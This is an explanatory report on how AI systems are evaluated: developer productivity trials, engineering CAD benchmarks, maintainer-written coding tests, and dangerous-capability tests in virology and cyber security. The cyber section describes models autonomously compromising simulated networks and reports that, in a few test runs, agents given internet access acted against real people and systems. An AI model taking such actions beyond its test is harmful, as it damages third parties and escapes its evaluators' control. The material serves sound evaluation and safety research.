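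The 19 per cent slowdown no longer describes what AI tools do for developers. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and the models have improved a great deal since then. Newer models have also surpassed the agent that produced no mergeable code. The share of test-passing changes that maintainers would reject is probably lower now too, since the newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developers' misjudgement of their own speed depends less on the model, so newer tools don't make self-reports reliable.

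METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments with fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout. This would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but might deter more of them from taking part. Trials in hospitals and law firms could face the same problem, because they are easiest to run before staff get used to a tool.

### Gains measured in companies

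Earlier studies had mostly found that AI helps programmers. Becker and colleagues cite two experiments with set tasks, in which developers with AI were 56 per cent faster in one and 21 per cent faster in the other. In the first, developers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests their code had to pass. Three studies of everyday work, two of them randomised trials with company staff, found that AI increased output by 14 to 51 per cent, measured in lines of code, saved changes or changes submitted for review.

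Output can rise without more work getting done, because AI may write longer code or a developer may split one change into three. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of forecast work, even though the tasks took them 19 per cent longer. That is roughly 24 per cent more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 ÷ 1.19), so a company that counted lines would have recorded a productivity gain. Some of the additional lines may have been useful, for instance as extra tests.

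Measures of developers' output miss increases in review work and faults that appear in companies' own records. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data that Faros AI collected on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than their output. The data have no comparison group, so other changes at these companies may be partly responsible. Still, more code with more faults would fit what the maintainers found, and the extra work falls on the colleagues who review it.

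The type of measurement explains only part of the disagreement between studies. Developers' experience probably also matters. A newcomer has to read a lot of code before changing anything, and an AI tool can shorten that reading, but the developers in METR's study had already made an average of 1,500 changes to their projects and knew where to look. The codebase matters too, because large, old projects have many unwritten rules that new ones lack. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

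The type of task may matter more than the size of the codebase. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 made one change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This account came from the payment company Stripe, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The two months are an estimate, not a measured comparison. That codebase is far larger than the projects in METR's trial, but such a migration mostly repeats one well-defined change, whereas METR's developers were making separate decisions about code they knew well.

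### Drawings, parts and buildings

Few benchmark tasks come from engineering outside software, but researchers published several tests in the second half of 2026. Most are about drawings or computer-aided design (CAD), in which engineers build digital models of parts and structures.

The simplest tests check whether a system can read a drawing. *AECV-Bench* (2026) has 192 questions about 21 drawings, such as what a room's area is or which spaces connect. For *LED-BENCH* (2026), annotators with engineering backgrounds first identified a practical reason for consulting each drawing, then specified the evidence and what a complete answer needs. Language models helped draft more questions, and the annotators checked each one against the drawing. Starting with the engineer's need makes the questions less likely to cover only what is easy to ask.

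*CivilCADBench* (2026) reports that professionals still had a large lead over AI models on construction drawings in DrawingVQA, a benchmark whose designers wrote the questions with practitioners. Two levels of the paper's own benchmark imitate a further step, reconstructing a digital model from flat drawings, which engineers do because owners of older bridges and buildings often have nothing else.

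*CEQuest* (2025) tests construction estimating, or predicting what a building will cost, with 101 multiple-choice and 63 true-or-false questions. The multiple-choice questions have three to six options, so random guessing would score between 29 and 40 per cent overall. The questions follow the stages in which people learn to read drawings and estimate. Scores are therefore better evidence of trainee-level knowledge than of whether a contractor could base a bid on the system's estimate.

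Tests of CAD require the system to produce something. *CADWorld* (2026) has 200 mechanical-design tasks based on tutorials, documentation, common workflows and the functions of FreeCAD, a CAD program. The tasks cover the software broadly but, as with any test based on tutorials, may favour work as imagined over work as done. Only three involve simulating how a part responds to loads or heat. *CAD-from-Code* (2026) uses a program to generate its 85 tasks. Four CAD experts checked that all the drawings were legible and consistent and that the parts resembled real ones, but this review could not establish whether anyone would need those parts.

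A CAD model can have the correct shape without being usable, much as a patch can pass its tests without being usable. For example, an engineer designing a mounting plate with a bolt hole near each corner would normally define each hole by its distance from the edges, so that the holes move when someone widens the plate. An AI system could instead place the holes at fixed positions. The two models would look identical until a colleague changed the width, and then the AI system's model would have its holes in the wrong places. Some of the 100 FreeCAD tasks in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) require the system to build a part and then edit it, but the system edits its own model, not one that somebody else made. The paper states that matching geometry and checked dimensions do not guarantee that future edits will work or that the design is sound engineering.

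*CADEngBench* (2026) adds physics simulation, which requires a load for each part. A language model proposes this load as a force, torque, pressure or temperature, and the benchmark treats it as an assumption about the scenario, not as proof of how the part would perform in service. The model may also suggest one recognised standard, but its instructions forbid it from judging whether the design complies.

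These limits are sensible, because an invented verdict on compliance would be worse than none, but they exclude some of the engineer's most important decisions. For a footbridge, someone has to find out how many people may stand on it at once and what the ground beneath it can bear. The old drawings may not show a pipe that a contractor added later. An engineer has to decide which standard applies and take legal responsibility for the design, and other people will revise it when the builder can't get the specified steel. A system could reproduce every drawing in these benchmarks correctly without ever having done any of this work. The benchmarks provide even less evidence about the work of electrical engineers and of process engineers, who design and run plants such as refineries, because much of it is done on live equipment.

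None of these benchmarks follows a design into construction or manufacture. A high score therefore doesn't show whether engineers would finish sooner, which METR tried to measure for developers in its trials, or would have to redo the work.

### When the judge has to live with the work

Maintainers' reviews changed METR's results because the maintainers judged what would happen to the code after the merge. But maintainers can't review every new model's code by hand, so Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to write maintainers' judgement down in advance. The researchers work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and specified which faults would make them refuse a merge. A change with any of those faults scores zero.

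In one task, the system has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the rest the old way. The user sees the same message either way, but if someone later redirects warnings to a file, only the first line will reach it. The maintainer counted this as a reason to reject the change.

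Each author checks the criteria by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writing a correct but unusual one to see whether it fails. Designers in other fields could do the same. For example, a pharmacist could write a discharge list that meets every criterion but would harm the patient, and the designer would learn which criterion was missing.

Claude Opus 4.8 led the first results in June 2026, scoring 13.4 per cent on the 50 hardest tasks and 51.8 per cent on all 150. Claude Fable 5 soon reached 29.3 per cent, apparently on the hardest set, and 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. The gap between those two scores reflects both the maintainers' standards and Cognition's selection of the hardest tasks. On APEX-SWE, whose tasks involve connecting programs or tracing faults in running ones, the best score on its maker Mercor's page is 67.6 per cent.

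Fixed criteria also hide disagreement among maintainers. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, so a second maintainer might not reject a change for the same reasons as the first. Criteria from one maintainer give consistent scores but don't show whether others on the project agree. A designer could check for agreement by having another maintainer review a sample of the changes that passed and failed.

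In other fields of engineering, a study like METR's would give AI-made drawings to engineers authorized to sign them, and record which ones they approve and why they return the rest. The engineers would need the site survey and the client's requirements, since they couldn't responsibly sign without them. Software maintainers can usually undo a bad merge, but an engineer may be legally liable for a structure for years, and so may return sound drawings out of caution. To measure how much of the rejection was due to caution, the study would have to include drawings that other engineers had already approved, without telling the reviewers which ones they were.

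## Dangerous-capability tests in biology and cyber security

Evaluators can ask a software maintainer whether a patch is good enough to merge, but they can't ask a terrorist or a criminal hacker whether an AI system's help was good enough. Dangerous-capability tests therefore depend on assumptions about who the attacker would be, how the attack would proceed and where the attacker would need help. Security specialists call these assumptions a threat model.

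### A threat model is a claim about workflow

A threat model specifies which steps of an attack are hard, and for whom. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the skill needed to carry out complex laboratory protocols as one of the main barriers to novices making biological weapons. The claim applies only to novices, because a trained virologist already has that skill.

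Suppose an attack has three steps, and a novice has a 90 per cent chance of completing the first, 60 per cent the second and 5 per cent the third (the figures are invented). The chance of completing all three is 2.7 per cent (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.05). Perfect help with the second step would raise it to only 4.5 per cent, but perfect help with the third would raise it to 54 per cent.

Different attackers also require different tests. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos 5.1, describes two concerns about chemical and biological weapons. One is that a model could help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. The other is that it could replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. Anthropic already treats several of its models as giving significant help of the first kind, so it concentrates on the second concern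 when assessing a new model. An experiment with novices can't measure that second risk, because doing so requires comparing scientists who have the model with scientists who don't.

### A virology test written by specialists

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Virology experts developed and reviewed its 279 questions, 172 of which require looking at an image. The questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, which virologists learn about mostly through practice. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

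*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert baseline score of about 22 per cent. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the person answering has to pick out all the true ones. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI and their colleagues.

The specialists' score looks low partly because the scoring is harsh. On a question with five statements, someone who judged each one correctly 74 per cent of the time would get all five right only 22 per cent of the time, if the mistakes were unrelated. The baseline also probably understates what the staff of a working laboratory know between them, because a virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask a colleague.

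AI models passed this baseline quickly. In 2025 the leading model outperformed 94 per cent of the expert virologists, even within their own specialities. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 per cent, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a new model). The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the company was still using the test in June, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

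Specialists wrote the questions, which seems to have made the answers harder to look up. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who could search the internet scored 5.1 per cent, while random guessing would score about 6 per cent on questions with four statements.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the information the models can provide. Ten people without a science background spent two months on written tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer computing task each. Those allowed to use AI could combine several leading models of mid-2025. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours.

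| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to about 17 per cent with it, or 3.4 times. The headline claim that they were 4.16 times as accurate is based on an odds ratio. The effect is large by either measure, but all the evidence from written tests comes from ten people.

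AI didn't help novices on a long virology design task: those with it scored 53 per cent and those without it 58 per cent. The researchers gave every participant the published paper on which the task was based, which removed the search for that paper from the workflow. AI may have helped most with that search. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which may have affected the result.

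Models alone often outscored the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49 per cent and novices with AI scored 25 per cent. As with the British patients, much of what the models knew didn't make it into the users' answers. Novices with AI beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions posted online.

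### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a similar comparison with real cells and equipment (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off.

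Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and used a virus common in research. Participants received each task's goal but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

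| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Kept cells alive and growing, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. So few people completed the core tasks (four with AI and five without) that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), so AI may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that a large effect is unlikely, which is a fair reading. AI may still have made some difference,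 because the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

The trial also tested specialists' beliefs about the workflow. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 per cent. All these figures were far too high. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. A threat model based on these expectations would have overestimated how much of a barrier growing cells is to novices and underestimated the barriers that stopped them.

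### Why the two trials point different ways

Both studies used models of the same generation and compared AI with ordinary internet access. Novices with AI scored five times as high on the written virology test, but AI had no clear effect on whether novices finished the core laboratory tasks.

Part of the explanation is that hands-on skill is hard to convey in text. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what a technique or a healthy dish of cells looks like. Novices may also not know what to ask. The questions in written tests use a specialist's vocabulary, whereas a beginner may not recognise which detail of a failed experiment matters.

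Poor use of the models may also have contributed. Participants had four hours of general training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. But those who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have solved the problem. Part of the problem was that the models often gave wrong sequences and supplies for the DNA assembly task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to request the right ones.

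Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, seem more alarming. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also says that when laboratory experiments go wrong, the best models give up to 90 per cent better help than human experts. AISI's internal studies found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but that finding needs a comparison group, since many of Hong and colleagues' novices succeeded at one such task without AI.

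These findings are compatible if AI helps novices plan an experiment much more than it helps them carry it out. Teran, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, similarly concludes that AI doesn't yet significantly help novices with hands-on tasks but helps substantially with computational biology. Both studies matter because an attacker who can hire a technician may need only the plan, while one working alone must also be able to carry it out.

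Even the laboratory trial differed from a real attempt, and not always in the same direction.

| Condition in the trial | Likely effect on novices' success |
|---|---|
| The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials | Higher |
| Participants did separate tasks, some of them simplified, and never had to combine them | Higher |
| Nobody could ask another person for help or study outside the sessions | Lower |
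| The work ended after eight weeks | Lower |
| The AI models dated from mid-2025 | Lower for the AI group |

Test conditions that make success easier for everyone can also hide some of AI's contribution. Because the laboratory was already in place, the trial couldn't test whether AI would help someone set one up.

### Attack plans and developers' own trials

Earlier studies asked people only for plans. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams of experts play malicious groups planning a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Access to the model had no measurable effect on how viable the plans were.

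Walsh (2024) reports that the study involved 15 groups of three and considers its findings inconclusive. The forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* highlights that the results were sensitive to who was in each team, a weakness the researchers acknowledged. With so few teams, one unusually capable group can hide a real effect or create a false one. Experts also have less to learn from a chatbot than novices do, so the result provided little evidence about novices, even for the models of the time.

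Anthropic used a similar design for an early uplift study. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of 8 to 10 contracted participants who had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for the other six developers it examined.

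By April 2026 the programme had grown. The system card that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview covers questioning by experts, an uplift trial on virology protocols, a second trial on catastrophic scenarios, and automated tests for each threat model. In the first trial, graders counted the critical failures in participants' protocols:

| Model that participants used | Average critical failures |
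|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

No participant produced a complete protocol, and in the scenario trial no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. Participants using Opus 4.6 did worse than those using its predecessor, so differences of about one failure could easily come from who took part, though the improvement with Mythos Preview may be real. The average doesn't show how close anyone came to succeeding, because a single critical failure may be enough to stop the work.

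Developers and AISI both have little time for better trials. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a staff member explains that the institute chose automated cyber tests partly because it often has only a short period to examine a model before release. An eight-week laboratory trial would take too long. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their last session, when newer models were already available. Such a trial is more useful for showing which automated tests to trust than for clearing a particular model.

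The automated tests also come from few sources. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where Götting works, says that developers of all the leading models have cited its tests in their safety documents. A fault in one test may therefore affect the results reported in all of those documents.

### Finding the costly stages of a cyber attack

Cyber tests can run entirely on computers, so they don't have the gap found in biology between writing a plan and having the hands-on skill to carry it out. The most common kind is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the AI system has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program or machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Security professionals have long used these exercises for training and competitions. Each exercise usually tests one skill, whereas a real attacker has to choose a target, break in, move around inside it and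 avoid being noticed.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) starts from how attackers work. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or skill. To find them, they used records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative resources each stage required in historical cases.

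This approach resembles a task analysis that takes its failure points from evidence. Its main idea is that AI is most dangerous where it lets attackers complete a resource-intensive stage with few resources. But the records cover only attacks that somebody detected, and attempts to use AI show only the uses that attackers have already thought of.

The researchers matched the bottlenecks to 50 private challenges from an outside company. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model for its time, solved 11 of them, including only 1 of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 6.25 per cent on exploiting software flaws and 40 per cent on avoiding detection and attribution. Most existing tests concentrated on exploitation, so an evaluator using them would have missed the stage where the model was strongest. The rates are rough because each group had so few challenges, but the difference shows how analysing real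 attacks can change the result of an evaluation.

The set-up was also restrictive. The model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, far fewer than a patient attacker would use.

### Simulated networks and professionals' times

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build for practice attacks. Its range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks in April 2026. It was also the first model to complete the range, but did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

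AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. If each step had the same chance of success and failures were unrelated, the success rate per step would have risen from about 96.3 to 98.4 per cent. A test of single steps would barely show that improvement, even though it doubles the number of successful attacks.

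A range's name can also suggest more than its result supports. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part, so the attempt did not test its ability to attack that equipment.

AISI also measures tasks by how long they take professionals. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks in its narrow set and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every 8 months for the best models, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate gives nearly a threefold increase and the second almost sixfold.

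These figures give officials a more intuitive sense of difficulty than a percentage does. But the time a professional needs is an imperfect guide, since some quick tasks are hard for models and some slow ones are easy. Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and AISI has few timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set could no longer show where the model's limit was.

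AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, to keep results comparable over time, though a real attacker would have no reason to observe such a limit. AISI says the limit understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six long tasks on every attempt with the limit, and solved the sixth every time as well when it was removed.

### A network with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones placed a chain of weaknesses for the attacker to find. For its hardest range, Zero Energy, AISI added stronger security and planted no route. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the American security company SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The models' only guidance was the goal of taking administrative control of a research network.

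*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
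| GPT-6 Astra | All completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 74 to 100 per cent for its success rate, so luck does not explain the result. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges, which may never have required it because they used planted weaknesses that somebody already knew how to exploit.

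AISI lists several conditions that made the attack easier than a real one. The models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and the network had no cloud services or real users. AISI had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, so the models' success is still worrying, but it is weaker evidence that they could break into a network whose defences all work as intended.

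Other conditions probably made the models seem less capable than they would be when used by a skilled attacker. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the attack could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test covers only attacks in which a person sets the goal and the model works alone from there.

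Active defenders are the most important thing missing from these tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that AI attackers succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time on ranges without them, and proposes adding AI agents that watch the network and respond. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that agents could complete a fair number of realistic attack tasks, but set off traps and left warning signs when under defensive pressure. Neither study included the Astra models. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but nobody responded to its warnings, so the results don't show whether a security team would have stopped the models during a 15-hour attack.

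Evaluators can avoid some of these doubts by testing on real systems. AISI ran several models against a copy of one of its own systems, with the same defences and detection as the live version. Every model found at least one flaw worth fixing, and nobody had designed those flaws for a test. However, one organisation's system can't represent all the others. The British government also began trying out AI models in its own cyber defence because, as DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) explains, tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use.

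A model given realistic tools can do harm during the test itself. In one cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work in October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These controls are sensible, but a test may underestimate a model's capabilities if the model has fewer tools than an attacker would give it.

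### Who stands in for the attacker

Evaluators can't recruit real attackers, so they use substitutes. Most of Hong and colleagues' novices were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. They received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study. A real attacker might be more determined, but would also have to buy materials without attracting attention and work in fear of arrest. The trial didn't reproduce either of these pressures, and an ethical trial probably couldn't.

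Experts, the usual alternative, can judge a model's answers and ask precise follow-up questions, so they may get much more out of it than novices do. This makes them suitable for estimating the most a model could contribute. They are less reliable at identifying what stops beginners, as the predictions for the laboratory trial showed. Recent learners are a better source, and evaluators can also observe beginners before deciding which steps count as barriers.

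Today's experts may also be the wrong model for future attackers. A penetration tester, who breaks into clients' systems with their permission, learned the job before AI agents could do much of it and plans attacks around limited working hours. Someone can now have an agent experiment for 15 hours for $168, so attacks that experts dismiss as too tedious may become practical. Stages that took the most effort in past breaches may become easy, while others become the bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt this way and plan to keep updating their analysis. Penetration testers also have less to lose than criminals if someone notices them, so they may underestimate how much staying hidden matters.

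A single substitute can't cover all these cases, so an evaluator could test novices with AI, experts with AI, and the AI system alone on the same tasks. If only the experts succeed, the system probably still depends on knowledge that few people have. If the system succeeds on its own, the user's skill matters less and many more people could misuse it.

### What secrecy does to review

The designer of a usefulness test can publish the success rate for each part of a job and let buyers decide how much each part matters. If evaluators published the same rates for a biological attack, an attacker could learn which steps to get help with and which to avoid. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to withhold tasks, answers and sometimes the threat model.

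Keeping a test private makes its mistakes harder to find. When specialists score 22 per cent on a private test, an outsider can't tell how much of the low score is due to hard questions and how much to disputed answers. The answers can't be mostly wrong, since Mythos Preview matched more than half of them, but a few faulty questions would matter when a developer is deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

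Developers also choose what to report about their own models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* recommends that Anthropic run more evaluations with people, commission independent risk assessments and work with outsiders on new tests of whether models can speed up experts. According to the review, Anthropic last introduced an automated test for the threat of models speeding up experts in May 2026.

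Much of what reviewers need is safe to publish. Hong and colleagues registered their main analysis in advance and described their participants, training, models and success criteria. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. Two of the funders each had a representative on that board, so it wasn't fully independent, but readers can see this and take it into account. AISI disclosed its router mistake. If a system card gives only an average number of critical failures, readers can't judge whether the participants resembled the people in the threat model, or whether there were enough of them to tell one model from another.

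## Stating what a score supports and deciding how much realism to buy

Readers have to trust the evaluator's description of a private test, but a public test can also mislead them if its report claims more than the test measured. A good report states exactly what the score supports, so that a hospital or law firm can decide whether it needs better evidence before using the system.

### The strongest claim a score supports

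Hua and colleagues propose three steps for working out what claim a score supports. The designer first names the work activity and says which parts of it the tasks leave out. The designer then describes the tested setting: what materials the system had and whether it had to find them, which tools it could use, what it could decide alone, and at which stage of the workflow it joined. Finally, the designer scores the work product, checking that it uses the right materials, stays within the system's role and gives the next person what they need. The supported claim is the strongest one that the score can justify given the results of these three steps.

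Hua and colleagues give one example from GDPval in which the system acts as a federal grants manager and builds a tool for assessing how risky applicants are, which an expert then compares with a professional's version. They classify the task as mainly inspection and design, not grant administration as a whole. In their view, the score supports a claim about producing a specified compliance document from a fixed request. The test doesn't connect the tool to a grant review, an approval or an audit trail, so it can't show whether a reviewer could use the tool to turn down a risky applicant.

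The three steps don't establish whether the tasks are a fair sample or whether graders agree, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge. Two people might also word the strongest claim differently. To check the wording, the designer can show the claim to a practitioner who hasn't seen the test and ask what they would now let the system do. If they name something the test didn't cover, the wording is too broad.

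The claim should also name the whole product, not just the model inside it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical clinical tools built on the same model. Asked about a drug interaction, one answers immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of the model alone can't show this difference. The paper also reports an experiment with three models, in which instructions to help users check answers greatly improved how well one model did so but had no measurable effect on another. A hospital that changes the model inside a product therefore needs to test the product again.

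### What conversations can test and what needs people

Raman and colleagues suggest publishing each benchmark with a BenchmarkCard, a short form on which the designer records the assumptions built into the test. A buyer then notes beside each assumption whether it holds in their own setting. The table adapts the form's questions to the discharge test.

| Question | Type of assumption | Answer for the discharge test | Does it hold on the ward? |
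|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Task | Current hospital pharmacists | Yes, if the ward has similar patients |
| Do the files contain all the information? | Task | No, the system must ask for some of it | Yes, but real people may not know the answers |
| Is there more than one exchange? | Task | Yes, in writing, with simulated people | Partly, because patients speak and may be confused |
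| Is the system's output final? | Outcome | Yes, graders mark the list as submitted | No, a pharmacist checks it first |
| What does the test measure? | Outcome | Usable lists and critical errors | No, the hospital wants fewer patients to come to harm |

A buyer can test task assumptions by collecting real conversations and comparing them with those in the benchmark. Outcome assumptions depend on what people do afterwards, so testing them requires an experiment with people or existing evidence that links the test's measure to the real outcome. Raman and colleagues roughly estimate that each type of assumption accounted for about half of the gap between test and use in the British chatbot experiment.

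They propose a staged evaluation. The buyer first compares the card with the intended use, then collects a sample of real interactions and measures how much the system's performance drops on them. Once the drop is acceptably small, the buyer ranks the outcome assumptions by importance and tests the most important ones with behavioural studies or randomised trials.

Raman and colleagues respond to the objection that this costs too much by saying that a few samples are enough to test task assumptions, but that is true only for large differences. If a system succeeds in 25 of 30 real conversations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 65 to 94 per cent, which could mean a serious problem or almost none. The researchers also say that nobody has yet validated the cards, so it isn't known whether they help buyers make better decisions.

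### A claim statement for the discharge test

A report on the discharge test could summarise its result as follows (the product and figures are invented):

> In November 2026, version 3 of the product prepared discharge medication lists for 60 simulated patients from the medical wards of one hospital. The work covered investigation, coordination and record-keeping. The product could read a copy of the hospital's records and exchange written messages with a simulated patient, relative, doctor and community pharmacy. Hospital pharmacists who had not written the cases judged 51 lists (85 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 73 to 93) usable without correction. Three lists (5 per cent, interval 1 to 14) contained a critical error. Pharmacists working with their usual tools and the same time limit produced 54 usable lists and two with a critical error. These results support using the product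 to draft lists in a trial on similar wards, with a pharmacist checking every draft. They do not show how well it would communicate with real patients, how many of its errors a busy pharmacist would catch, or whether fewer patients would be harmed.

A sales brochure would probably shorten this to "85 per cent accurate", so the limits belong in the same paragraph as the score.

### The case for cheap tests

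Building that test would take pharmacists many hours. An outsider could write a drug-interaction quiz in a few days and run it on every new model the day it comes out. If both tests rank the models in the same order, the extra work may seem pointless.

There is good evidence that cheap tests can rank models similarly to expensive, realistic ones. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) used AI models to write 50 test questions for each of 43 occupations in GDPval. They estimate that their questions cost less than $1,000 to produce and GDPval's more than $500,000. Within each occupation, the two tests' rankings of ten models had an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This corresponds to a typical difference of about two places. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since GDPval has only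 30 tasks per occupation. Wan and colleagues concede that GDPval's tasks are better because they test more advanced abilities and require finished work.

Scores on existing benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. Four of the twelve, including GDPval, imitate paid work or tasks that require tools. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variation in scores on these four, and a more detailed statistical model explained only 81 per cent. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models between Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

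Improving a test doesn't always make it more informative. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared tests of common sense with revised versions. Models ranked in mostly the same order on both, and the revised versions did not predict performance on other tasks substantially better.

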